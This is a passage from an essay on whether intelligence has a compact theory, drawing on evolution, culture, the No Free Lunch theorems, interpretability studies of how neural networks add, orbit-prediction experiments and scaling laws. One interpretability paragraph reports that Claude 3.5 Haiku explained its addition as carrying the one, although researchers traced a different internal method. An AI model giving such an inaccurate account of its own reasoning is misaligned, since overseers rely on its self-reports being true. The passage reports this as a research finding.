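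If the same tissue can learn to handle sights or sounds, the genes probably don't specify a separate mechanism for each. But ferrets evolved to have both senses, and the rewired vision was less sharp than normal. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that such experiments reveal abilities the cortex already had, rather than giving it a new function. Even on their reading, a patch of cortex can do more than its usual job.

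### The general factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He attributed this to a general factor, which he called g. One could take g as a sign of a single mechanism that contributes to every kind of thinking.

The same pattern can arise without any such mechanism, as Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small abilities that vary independently, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities, so their scores correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. The results would suggest a strong general factor, although the mind has only these small abilities. Another explanation is that separate abilities help one another grow. For example, a large vocabulary makes it easier to learn history. Koenigshofer describes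 supporters of this "mutualism" who treat g as merely a weighted sum of test scores.

Genetic studies since then are consistent with many small causes. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues linked 205 regions of the genome to intelligence, nearly all with tiny effects. The general factor looks weak in other animals. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues collected 555 correlations between cognitive tasks and found an average of 0.185.

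A more basic reason not to rely on g here is that it measures how people differ, while the objection to Ngo is about something they all share. If everyone had exactly the same general-purpose reasoner, it would cause no differences in scores, so factor analysis could not detect it.

### How much culture explains

Getting from handaxes to reactors took people many generations. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people succeed mainly because each generation learns from the one before and adds a little. He describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later made their own, but left out steps the Yandruwandha used to remove a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They ate large amounts, grew steadily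 weaker and died. Their brains were much the same as those of the people who lived there comfortably, but they hadn't learned how to prepare nardoo safely.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well in tasks about space, quantity and cause. In social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a gaze, the children succeeded about three quarters of the time and the apes about a third. The researchers concluded that humans have special skills for learning from others, which appear before any large advantage in general reasoning. Critics often object that the children interacted with a member of their own species and the apes did not. Older children also do far better than apes in the tasks about space, quantity and cause, and culture may not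 fully explain this.

Hanson finds the cultural explanation convincing. He thinks the key step was becoming good enough at watching others, copying them, controlling one's hands and making distinct sounds. Each of these could be a modest improvement on what chimpanzees can do. Once people were good enough at them, they could accumulate inventions without a great change in the brain's architecture.

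Henrich had earlier turned this kind of accumulation into a model, using the Price equation. Suppose everyone in a group of N people tries to copy the most skilled member. On average the copies fall short of the original by an amount α, but they vary, and β measures how much. Occasionally someone does better than the person she copied. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

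Δz̄ = β(0.577 + ln N) − α.

Larger groups have more chances of a lucky improvement. If α is seven times β, skill grows only in groups of more than about 616 people. If the task is slightly harder to copy, so that α is eight times β, the threshold rises to about 1,674. Henrich used the model in 2004 to explain why Tasmanians apparently lost some of their tools after rising seas cut them off from the mainland. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological record doesn't support a link between population size and tools. The model doesn't explain α and β, which depend on how people learn.

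Salamon and colleagues found that culture, like the brain, mixes the general with the specialised. Simple general inventions such as the scientific method and markets made communities much more capable, but so did a long series of specialised ones, including potato farming and plastics. If much of what people can do comes from accumulated recipes, we can infer less about the individual brain from the reactor in the handaxe argument than it first seemed.

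However, culture can't replace the learner's own ability to learn. Chimpanzees raised in human homes learned to use cups and some hand signs, but none learned algebra. Henrich's argument therefore explains much of how people came to invent reactors, but much less of how any person can understand one.

### How selection can prepare a mind for the new

If the brain does have some general ability, we need to explain how it evolved. Koenigshofer reports that Cosmides and Tooby saw a paradox here, because selection can't build adaptations to problems that have never occurred before.

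They also argued against a mind made only of general mechanisms. An animal could do an unlimited number of things at any moment, and a blank all-purpose reasoner has no way to tell which of them matter, so it might keep solving problems unrelated to survival.

Chiappe and MacDonald answer that motives do this sorting. A hungry child wants food and knows she has succeeded when her hunger eases, but she still has to find a way to get it. She can cry, copy her brother or work out a plan. Any mechanism that helps her reach the goal can spread, however general it is. They add that parts of Europe changed repeatedly from moist forest to cold steppe during the past million years, sometimes within decades, and that flexible animals would have coped better than ones with fixed responses.

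Their example from another species is the raven. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on long strings. To reach it, a raven had to pull up a length of string with its beak, hold it down with a foot and repeat this several times. Some birds did this soon after seeing the string, without prolonged trial and error. The sequence was new, though each movement may have been innate.

Koenigshofer thinks Chiappe and MacDonald avoid the paradox only by redefining adaptation. They require a mechanism to have been useful "with sufficient frequency", and he replies that frequency is just another word for recurrence. To show how selection can act on recurring relations instead, he divides each problem E into two parts,

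E = I + n,

where I is the recurring relation, such as cause and effect, and n is the new detail, which cancels out over many generations. For example, another psychologist, Satoshi Kanazawa, had called a fire near camp a new problem because lightning never strikes twice in the same place. Koenigshofer objects that Newton could never have found a law of gravity if each falling apple were new in this sense. The place may be new, but fire still spreads through dry brush and water still puts it out.

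The two sides are closer than Koenigshofer suggests, since the need for food recurs as surely as cause and effect does. They differ more about what a theory would contain. Koenigshofer's would start from a short list of relations, while the other side's would also need a theory of working memory and planning. Neither account explains step by step how a brain gets from these starting points to a proof about primes.

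The immune system shows that natural selection can equip animals to deal with things their ancestors never encountered. The body shuffles gene segments to make an enormous variety of antibodies, and the cells whose antibodies fit an invader multiply. In the early twentieth century, Karl Landsteiner found that animals make antibodies against chemicals that had never existed outside a laboratory. Natural selection could build this system because infections recur, even when the particular germ is new.

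Macfarlane Burnet set out the principle behind the immune system in 1957. It can be stated in a sentence or two, although immunologists have since added a great deal of detail. The immune system supports Ngo's opponents better than rabbits support Ngo, because a body uses the same method against every new germ, much as a person uses one mind in many fields. This is only one case, but in it researchers looked for a simple idea behind wide competence and found one.

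### No free lunch

A general learner also needs a suitable world. David Wolpert proved this for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved a related result for optimisation in 1997. These are the No Free Lunch theorems.

Suppose three objects, A, B and C, are each labelled "yes" or "no". There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labellings. If you learn that A and B are both "yes", only two remain, yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no. If all eight were equally likely at the start, C is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Someone who expects the pattern to continue will be right half the time, as will someone who expects it to break or who tosses a coin. This holds whichever two labels you see. More generally, averaged over all possible functions, no method of learning does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen.

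The result changes as soon as some labellings are more common than others. Suppose all three labels agree 80 per cent of the time, with "all yes" and "all no" equally common, and the other six labellings share the remaining 20 per cent equally. After two yeses, the probability that C is "yes" is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2/6) = 0.92.

A learner that expects patterns to continue now does very well, while one that expects them to break does very badly. The first learner succeeds because its assumption suits the world, not because it has become cleverer.

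Salamon and colleagues argue that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must have something in common that makes them intelligible to it. That common feature may be simplicity. A function that assigns yes or no to each item in a long list can be stored as a string of bits. Fewer than one in 500 of all possible strings can be shortened by ten bits or more, so nearly all such functions are patternless. Real data are far more compressible, and in 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that this is why the same preference for simple patterns helps learners in many fields.

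A theory of intelligence may therefore be partly a theory of regularities in the world. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law of this kind in 1987. When an animal learns that one thing has an important consequence, it must decide how far to expect the same from similar things. Shepard argued that the probability of doing so should fall exponentially with the distance d between them:

g(d) = e^(−kd),

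where k sets how fast it falls. If the probability is halved at a distance of 1, it is a quarter at 2 and an eighth at 3. Shepard derived the curve from the assumption that things with the same consequence tend to form a connected group of unknown size. Koenigshofer notes that researchers have confirmed it in many species, including insects.

This is a class law with real content, and it applies to minds with very different brains. But the distance is psychological, not physical. Researchers usually have to infer how far apart two colours or sounds are for a person or animal from that individual's own responses, much as biologists have to count offspring to find fitness. The law also concerns only one simple step in thinking. A whole theory of intelligence could be compact if a few such regularities explain most of a general mind's success, but it would be much longer if chemistry, chess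 and courtship each depend mainly on their own.

### Whether human intelligence is general at all

Some researchers reject the objection's starting point. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (15 December 2025), a podcast interview, the AI researcher Yann LeCun discussed why he expects language models to fall short of human-level intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he also said "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He called human generality an illusion and gave the example of chess, where machines easily beat people because people lack the memory to search through many possible moves.

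LeCun had put numbers to this argument in an earlier interview clip, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into yes and no. A brain with 100 trillion connections that each stored ten bits could be in at most 2^(10^15) states. The exponent for the brain has 16 digits, while the exponent for the ways to sort the patterns has 301,030, so the brain can represent almost none of them.

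He also thought that vision would never develop normally if someone scrambled the fibres at random. The ferret experiments are compatible with this, because neighbouring points in the eye still sent their signals mostly to neighbouring points in the cortex. The cortex may not need information that its signals come from an eye, but it seems to depend on nearby signals being related.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He calls a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains come close to this because they are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He also finds people's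 invention of chess more remarkable than their imperfect play, since their brains evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun and three colleagues replied in February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains were approximately Turing machines, this would not show that human intelligence is general, because people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. We feel general, they say, because we can't perceive our blind spots. They consider even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, good only by human standards. They propose replacing the goal of general AI with systems that adapt quickly to new tasks and can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do.

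Both sides accept that people can learn a great many things but not everything, and neither argument bears directly on the objection to Ngo. LeCun measures human ability against all possible functions, nearly all of which are patternless and useless. A mind could learn none of the patternless ones and still master every science. Hassabis sets his standard too low, because a home computer from 1980 could also carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

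The generality that needs explaining lies between these standards. People become competent, in a reasonable time, at tasks that natural selection never prepared them for. Goldfeder and colleagues come closest to denying this by saying that humans adapt within the range of tasks they evolved to address. But they also say that people can quickly learn a wide range of incredible things, and their examples of human specialisation include medicine and advanced mathematics. To keep both claims, they would have to explain what foraging and advanced mathematics have in common, and a good explanation would be a large part of the theory that Ngo doubted.

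LeCun and Hassabis still disagree more about machines than about people. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both considered current systems far from human-level intelligence. By May, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), Hassabis thought general AI was possible within five years, while LeCun suggested that language models weren't intelligent at all. LeCun's reason was that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training. By that standard, dealing with the unfamiliar is central to intelligence, even if LeCun doesn't want to call it general.

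## What has been found inside trained neural networks

Ngo's evidence that intelligence is messy included neural networks, which he considered the closest replica of it so far. Networks are much easier to examine than brains because engineers can read and change every weight. In 2018 researchers could rarely explain what a network did with its weights. They have since worked out how some networks perform particular tasks, and the mechanisms range from a neat piece of trigonometry to hundreds of partial rules.

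### Tracing a computation

A network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind language models. They contain attention heads, which move information from one part of the text to another, and neurons, which respond to particular patterns. To find which parts matter for an arithmetic problem, researchers run the network on two inputs, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". They then repeat the first run but replace one part's output with its output from the second. If the network becomes less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that part affects the answer. Researchers can also replace a part's output with its average over many inputs, which removes whatever the part contributes for this particular input. In a third method, probing, they fit a simple formula that estimates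 a quantity, such as the sum, from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. The parts that together produce most of a behaviour are called a circuit.

### Addition by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known tidy mechanism, found in a small transformer trained to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. A clock adds modulo 12. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 + 9 is 240 + 270 = 510 degrees. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 150, which is 5 o'clock.

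The network had learned to add by rotating angles in much this way. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, which together give a point on a circle. It then combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The angle w is k/113 of a full turn, where k is a whole number. The network adds up the results for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.998, so a small error in the calculation could make the network choose it.

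Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing frequencies from the network. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five key frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent. A formula made of the five cosines also accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores.

The network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly became almost perfect on the rest too. The trigonometric mechanism had grown gradually alongside the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped only when training removed the memorised part. For some time, the network contained both a list of special cases and a general method, but its test scores gave little sign of the general method.

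### Different algorithms for the same sum

Other networks add differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied similar transformers that add modulo 59, including some whose attention heads couldn't adjust to the input. These networks mostly average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock, 8 and 9 add up to 5, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 255 degrees. The numbers 2 and 3 also add up to 5, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 75 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 5 are on this same line through the centre. A network can therefore find the answer from the line the midpoint is on, or from the pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

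This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensated by using several circles at once. When the researchers left it only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. Other networks used more complicated procedures, or several procedures in parallel.

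*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes conflicting findings from earlier work. One team had proposed a single account of how networks learn modular addition and how they learn to combine shuffles of a list. Another team then trained networks on the shuffling task under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. Together with the pizza result, this seemed to refute the idea that networks learn similar solutions to similar problems.

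McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each neuron responds to a set of candidate answers, and the correct answer stands out because neurons of every frequency respond to it. The researchers found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention heads.

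They also proved a result about how many frequencies such a procedure needs. Suppose the procedure picks frequencies at random, and we want at least an even chance that the correct answer scores higher than every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. Their formula gives four frequencies for addition modulo 113 and eight for addition modulo 11,300.

Later work suggests the same. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) derives the pizza's flat discs as a projection of a more general shape, the torus, or ring doughnut. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement of numbers a robust regularity and cites seven earlier studies that found it. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on the level of detail at which they are compared. Two sorting programs, for example, can follow the same steps but store their data differently.

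These findings make it less likely that trained networks are always messy. But modular addition is exceptionally regular, so a learner has a good chance of finding a regular solution, and most of what a language model learns to do lacks that regularity.

### A bag of heuristics

Ordinary arithmetic is a harder test, because language models learn it from text along with everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four models do it, mainly Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. A few attention heads combine the two numbers and the operator at the end of the prompt, and neurons in the middle and later layers then make an answer increasingly likely. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

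The researchers call what these neurons do a "bag of heuristics". One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. In a simplified case, suppose that a second neuron favours results ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both rules. A third neuron that favours results between 140 and 160 would then pick out 158, the answer to 226 − 68.

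Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to types of rule like these. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on the sums to which that rule applied, and by much less on other sums. No single rule was essential, because each sum relied on several. In the model Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. They also found that the rules had accumulated gradually during Pythia's training, with no sign that a tidier method had come first.

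These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the rules for much of its arithmetic, but the researchers chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people would recognise. Llama3-8B also treats every number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it can't easily add column by column as children do. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model reading one digit at a time might work differently.

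*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a similar division of labour in how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school, rather than the method the researchers had traced. The part that handled 6 and 9 was also active in quite different texts, such as when the model inferred a journal's year from its volume number. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

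### Signs of a shared mechanism

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports more order in the same kind of model. According to the paper, three language models represent numbers as points on helices, which combine circles like those in the modular-addition networks with a straight line for size. The models appear to add a and b by combining their helices into one for a + b, much as in the clock algorithm.

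In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, although it arranges the months in a circle and so could have added modulo 12. It uses the same addition mechanism for questions about other cycles, and 28 neurons in one layer are active in all of them. These neurons form separate groups that track the sum with different periods, such as 2, 5 and 10.

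The two pictures may be compatible. A neuron that responds to even results looks like an isolated rule on its own, but it could belong to a group that tracks the sum with a period of 2. McCracken and colleagues' procedure also works by combining many partial clues. One short rule generates all the clues in their networks, but nobody has found a rule that generates all the rules a language model uses for arithmetic.

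More recent work doesn't settle which picture is better. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes training that improved a model's internal representation of numbers, although its accuracy still collapsed on sums with more digits. Poor representation of longer numbers may be part of the cause, but the model hadn't learned a method that worked for numbers of every length. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that a simple formula related accuracy to the length of the numbers for two language models but not for Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. When the prompt forced Gemini Pro to work digit by digit, the formula fitted it too. Gemini Pro may normally use different methods for different lengths, though this is conjecture based only on its answers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes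 that even the best models have difficulty with carrying, and questions whether models rely on the circuits that researchers have traced. It finds no consensus on whether language models reason abstractly or depend on memory and heuristics, and suggests that they probably do both.

It is also unclear whether larger models are tidier inside. Nikankin and colleagues got similar results for versions of Llama3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, which is evidence against a strong trend in either direction. But this is one comparison on one task, and both are much weaker than the best models of 2026.

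### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that also explains many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that makes predictions as good as Kepler's also learns something like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions, including in solar systems that were not in its training data.

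The researchers then gave the network a little training on a new task, to see how it would extrapolate. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A learner that already relies on this law should need few examples to predict forces. The researchers gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

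They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 other solar systems and used a program to search for the equation that best described its predictions. For five samples, the program found five different equations, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and did not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

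Vafa and colleagues found the same thing with the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, and each network's top prediction was a legal move at least about 90 per cent of the time. They then trained a network to reconstruct the board from the moves. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned roughly as much of the board as it needed to predict moves.

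The force test is somewhat unfair. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so a planet's mass hardly affected its path, although it did affect the force on the planet. Nobody could have worked out the mass from the path. But this doesn't explain why distance was missing from some of the equations, and the network also did badly on a broader test that used 100 functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities.

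*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to Vafa and colleagues, traced much of the failure to the way the data represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random list of numbers. At the start of training, two neighbouring bins were therefore as unrelated as two distant ones, and the network never learned an accurate map of space. Making the lists longer didn't help, but using fewer bins did. It also helped to give the network the coordinates directly and add noise during training, so that it learned to recover from small errors.

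With these changes, a network that could use the previous 100 positions learned ellipses. Probes could read the dimensions of the orbit from its internal numbers almost perfectly, but they read the force less accurately. When the researchers let the network use only the last two positions, the result was reversed, and the probes recovered the force almost perfectly. The reason is that, over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is roughly

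r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²,

where a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that has only two positions must therefore supply the acceleration in some form, so the restriction pushes it strongly towards Newton's solution.

Although Newton's theory is more fundamental, the Newtonian network made worse long-range predictions than the one that fitted ellipses, because errors affected it more. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training, but they didn't test this. Because planetary motion has the same compact theory in both experiments, their result also shows that the lack of a recognisable law in the first network was partly due to the format of its data.

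### Whether a short description exists

A network can perform well within a domain using either a general method or many partial rules, so we can't tell from its performance which it has. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares a language model to a jury in which a new panel arrives each day and works from the notes that earlier panels left. Some jurors reason well and others rely on superficial signs, but the jury gives a single verdict. A correct answer may therefore come from unsound mechanisms, and a model may answer wrongly despite having a sound mechanism because others outweighed it.

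They think we can usually infer more from a person's performance than from a network's. Someone who explains a disease well can probably also diagnose it, because human abilities tend to go together even though the brain does many things at once. If so, a network resembles human intelligence less closely than Ngo's argument requires, and what we find inside one is weaker evidence about the human mind.

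Performance outside the training range is more informative. The model that failed on longer sums and the network that failed to predict forces had both done well on familiar cases, and their failures suggested that neither had a general method. This partly supports the objection from human generality, although a network with a general method can also fail if it represents a new problem badly.

The evidence from networks supports Ngo's premise that they are messy, at least for language models. It supports his conclusion less, because failing to find a short description doesn't show that none exists. Modular addition, like matrix multiplication, turned out to be less messy than it had looked. Within about two years, research on it went from one neat algorithm to several apparently unrelated ones, and then to a common description of them.

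The stronger claim may also be impossible to prove for any particular network. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent set of axioms there is a length beyond which nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular string of symbols has no shorter exact description. A network's weights are such a string. But researchers don't need an exact description. Nanda and colleagues' formula left 5 per cent of the variation unexplained and still showed how the network adds. The best evidence that no comparable account exists for a language model would be repeated failure to find one with good tools, and researchers have had such tools for only a few years.

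## Laws that describe neural networks from the outside

A litre of air at room temperature holds about 25 billion trillion molecules, too many for anyone to follow. But the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, gives the air's pressure P from its volume V, its temperature T, the amount of gas n and a constant R. Warming air in a sealed steel bottle from 300 to 360 kelvins raises its pressure by a fifth, whatever each molecule is doing. Neural networks might obey similar laws, even if nobody can list the partial rules inside them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* and think a science of such laws is emerging. They point out that Kepler, Boyle and Ohm found their laws by measurement, before anyone could derive them from more basic principles.

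### Predicting loss from size and data

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0.69 if p is 1/2 and 4.6 if p is 1/100. The average loss over a large amount of text measures how well the model predicts.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that one formula fitted their losses:

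L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Here N is the number of parameters (the network's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every word that people write. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited model and limited text.

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from one of the published graphs in 2024 and found that the original constants fitted it poorly. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. We can use them to compare two DeepMind models that took similar amounts of computing to train. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion.

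| Model | E | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited text | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.131 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla should therefore be the better model, even though it is a quarter of Gopher's size. Hoffmann's team had built it because their own fits implied this, and it beat Gopher on most tests. The largest models used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters, so the prediction held far outside the range of the data.

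The constants depend on the text, how developers divide it into tokens and the design of the network, so researchers have to measure them again for each family of models. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory yet reliably predicts the exponents in realistic settings, though candidate explanations include the number of dimensions along which the data vary and power laws hidden in the tasks. The fitness of Lenski's bacteria also followed a power law, but biologists could at least derive that law's form from two general assumptions.

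The formula also doesn't predict which abilities a model will have. A loss of 2.00 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of 13.5 per cent, and a loss of 1.97 means 13.9 per cent. That small change accompanied a rise from 60 to 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Nobody could have worked out the MMLU scores from the losses, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have nothing to do with exams.

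Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly as the loss gradually falls. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right only 11 per cent of the time, since 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107. If its accuracy per digit rises to 95 per cent, that figure rises to 60 per cent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported leaps come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. This helps explain the leaps, but forecasting them still requires the accuracy per digit, which the scaling law doesn't provide.

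### Why large networks don't just memorise

When Kosoy cited computational learning theory as evidence that intelligence has exact laws, the theory's best-known guarantees didn't work for large neural networks. Many of them relied on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a page have dimension 3, because they can divide three points (not in a row) into two groups in all eight ways but can't do this for any four points. The guarantees are strong only when the number of training examples is much larger than this dimension.

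In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on a standard collection of photographs with random labels, and the networks learned the labels perfectly. Networks of the same design also did well on new photographs when trained on the correct labels. A guarantee based only on what a network could fit can't explain that success, because these networks could fit even random labels.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the solution had existed for decades. Another kind of guarantee depends on the particular network that training produces. In its simplest form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

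true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The number of training examples is n, and P is the weight we gave this network before seeing the data. We can choose any weights that add up to no more than 1, so we can favour networks that compress into small files. If the compressed file has C bits, ln(1/P) is at most about 0.69C + 2 ln C.

In an invented example with 50,000 training photographs and δ = 0.05, the formula adds about 15 to the training error of a network with a million uncompressed 32-bit weights, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If the same network compresses to 8,000 bits, the added term is 0.24, so a network that makes no mistakes in training will be wrong on at most 24 per cent of new photographs. Wilson cites a real network with millions of weights and a guaranteed error of at most 16.6 per cent on photographs in ten categories, where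 guessing would be wrong 90 per cent of the time. A network that has memorised random labels compresses badly, because random labels have no pattern, so the formula correctly gives no useful guarantee for it.

Wilson shows that an ordinary curve can behave in the same way. He fits points on a graph with a formula that includes powers of x up to x¹⁵⁰ and penalises higher powers more heavily. If the points lie on a straight line, the best fit is that line. If they are pure noise, the best fit uses higher powers and still passes through every point. He attributes the success of neural networks to the same combination of flexibility and a preference for simple solutions.

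A trained network that compresses well has a much shorter description than its weights suggest, which is evidence against networks being entirely messy. But the compressed file is no easier to understand than the original. And the guarantee about performance on new examples assumes that they come from the same source as the training examples. It covers more photographs of cats and lorries, but not a move from photographs to chess, so it doesn't explain generality.

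Wilson explains generality using Goldblum and colleagues' point that real data also favour simple patterns. He notes that language models trained only on text can forecast series of measurements about as well as some models built for the purpose. He says several things are still poorly understood, including how networks learn useful notions of similarity so efficiently and why larger networks often compress into smaller files than smaller networks do.

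### A mechanics of training

Simon and colleagues want a theory of the whole training process, which they call learning mechanics. One of their best examples concerns the size of the steps that a network takes in training. In gradient descent, the standard method, a program repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the loss. Suppose that there is one weight, x, and that the loss is ½sx², where s measures how sharply the loss curves. Its slope is sx, so a step of size η takes the weight to

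x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x.

If s is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With η = 0.1 and s = 30, the weight goes from 1 to −2, then to 4 and −8.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they used the whole training set for each step, the sharpest curvature usually rose until it was close to the limit of 2/η and then stayed there, without training failing. They saw this in networks of several designs. Later work explained that the curvature stays there because overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Nobody has a quantitative explanation for the initial rise in realistic networks.

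Engineers already use some of this theory. The best step size for training normally changes as a network gets wider, so finding it for a very large model would require training that model many times. Theorists studied what happens as the width grows without limit and worked out how to rescale a network so that the best step size stays nearly constant. Engineers can then find the step size on a small model and use it on a large one.

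Simon and colleagues also report that networks of different designs often end up alike. For example, two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting point. This is encouraging for the search for class laws because it suggests that many design details don't matter. Simon and colleagues concede that how alike two networks look inside depends on the method of comparison.

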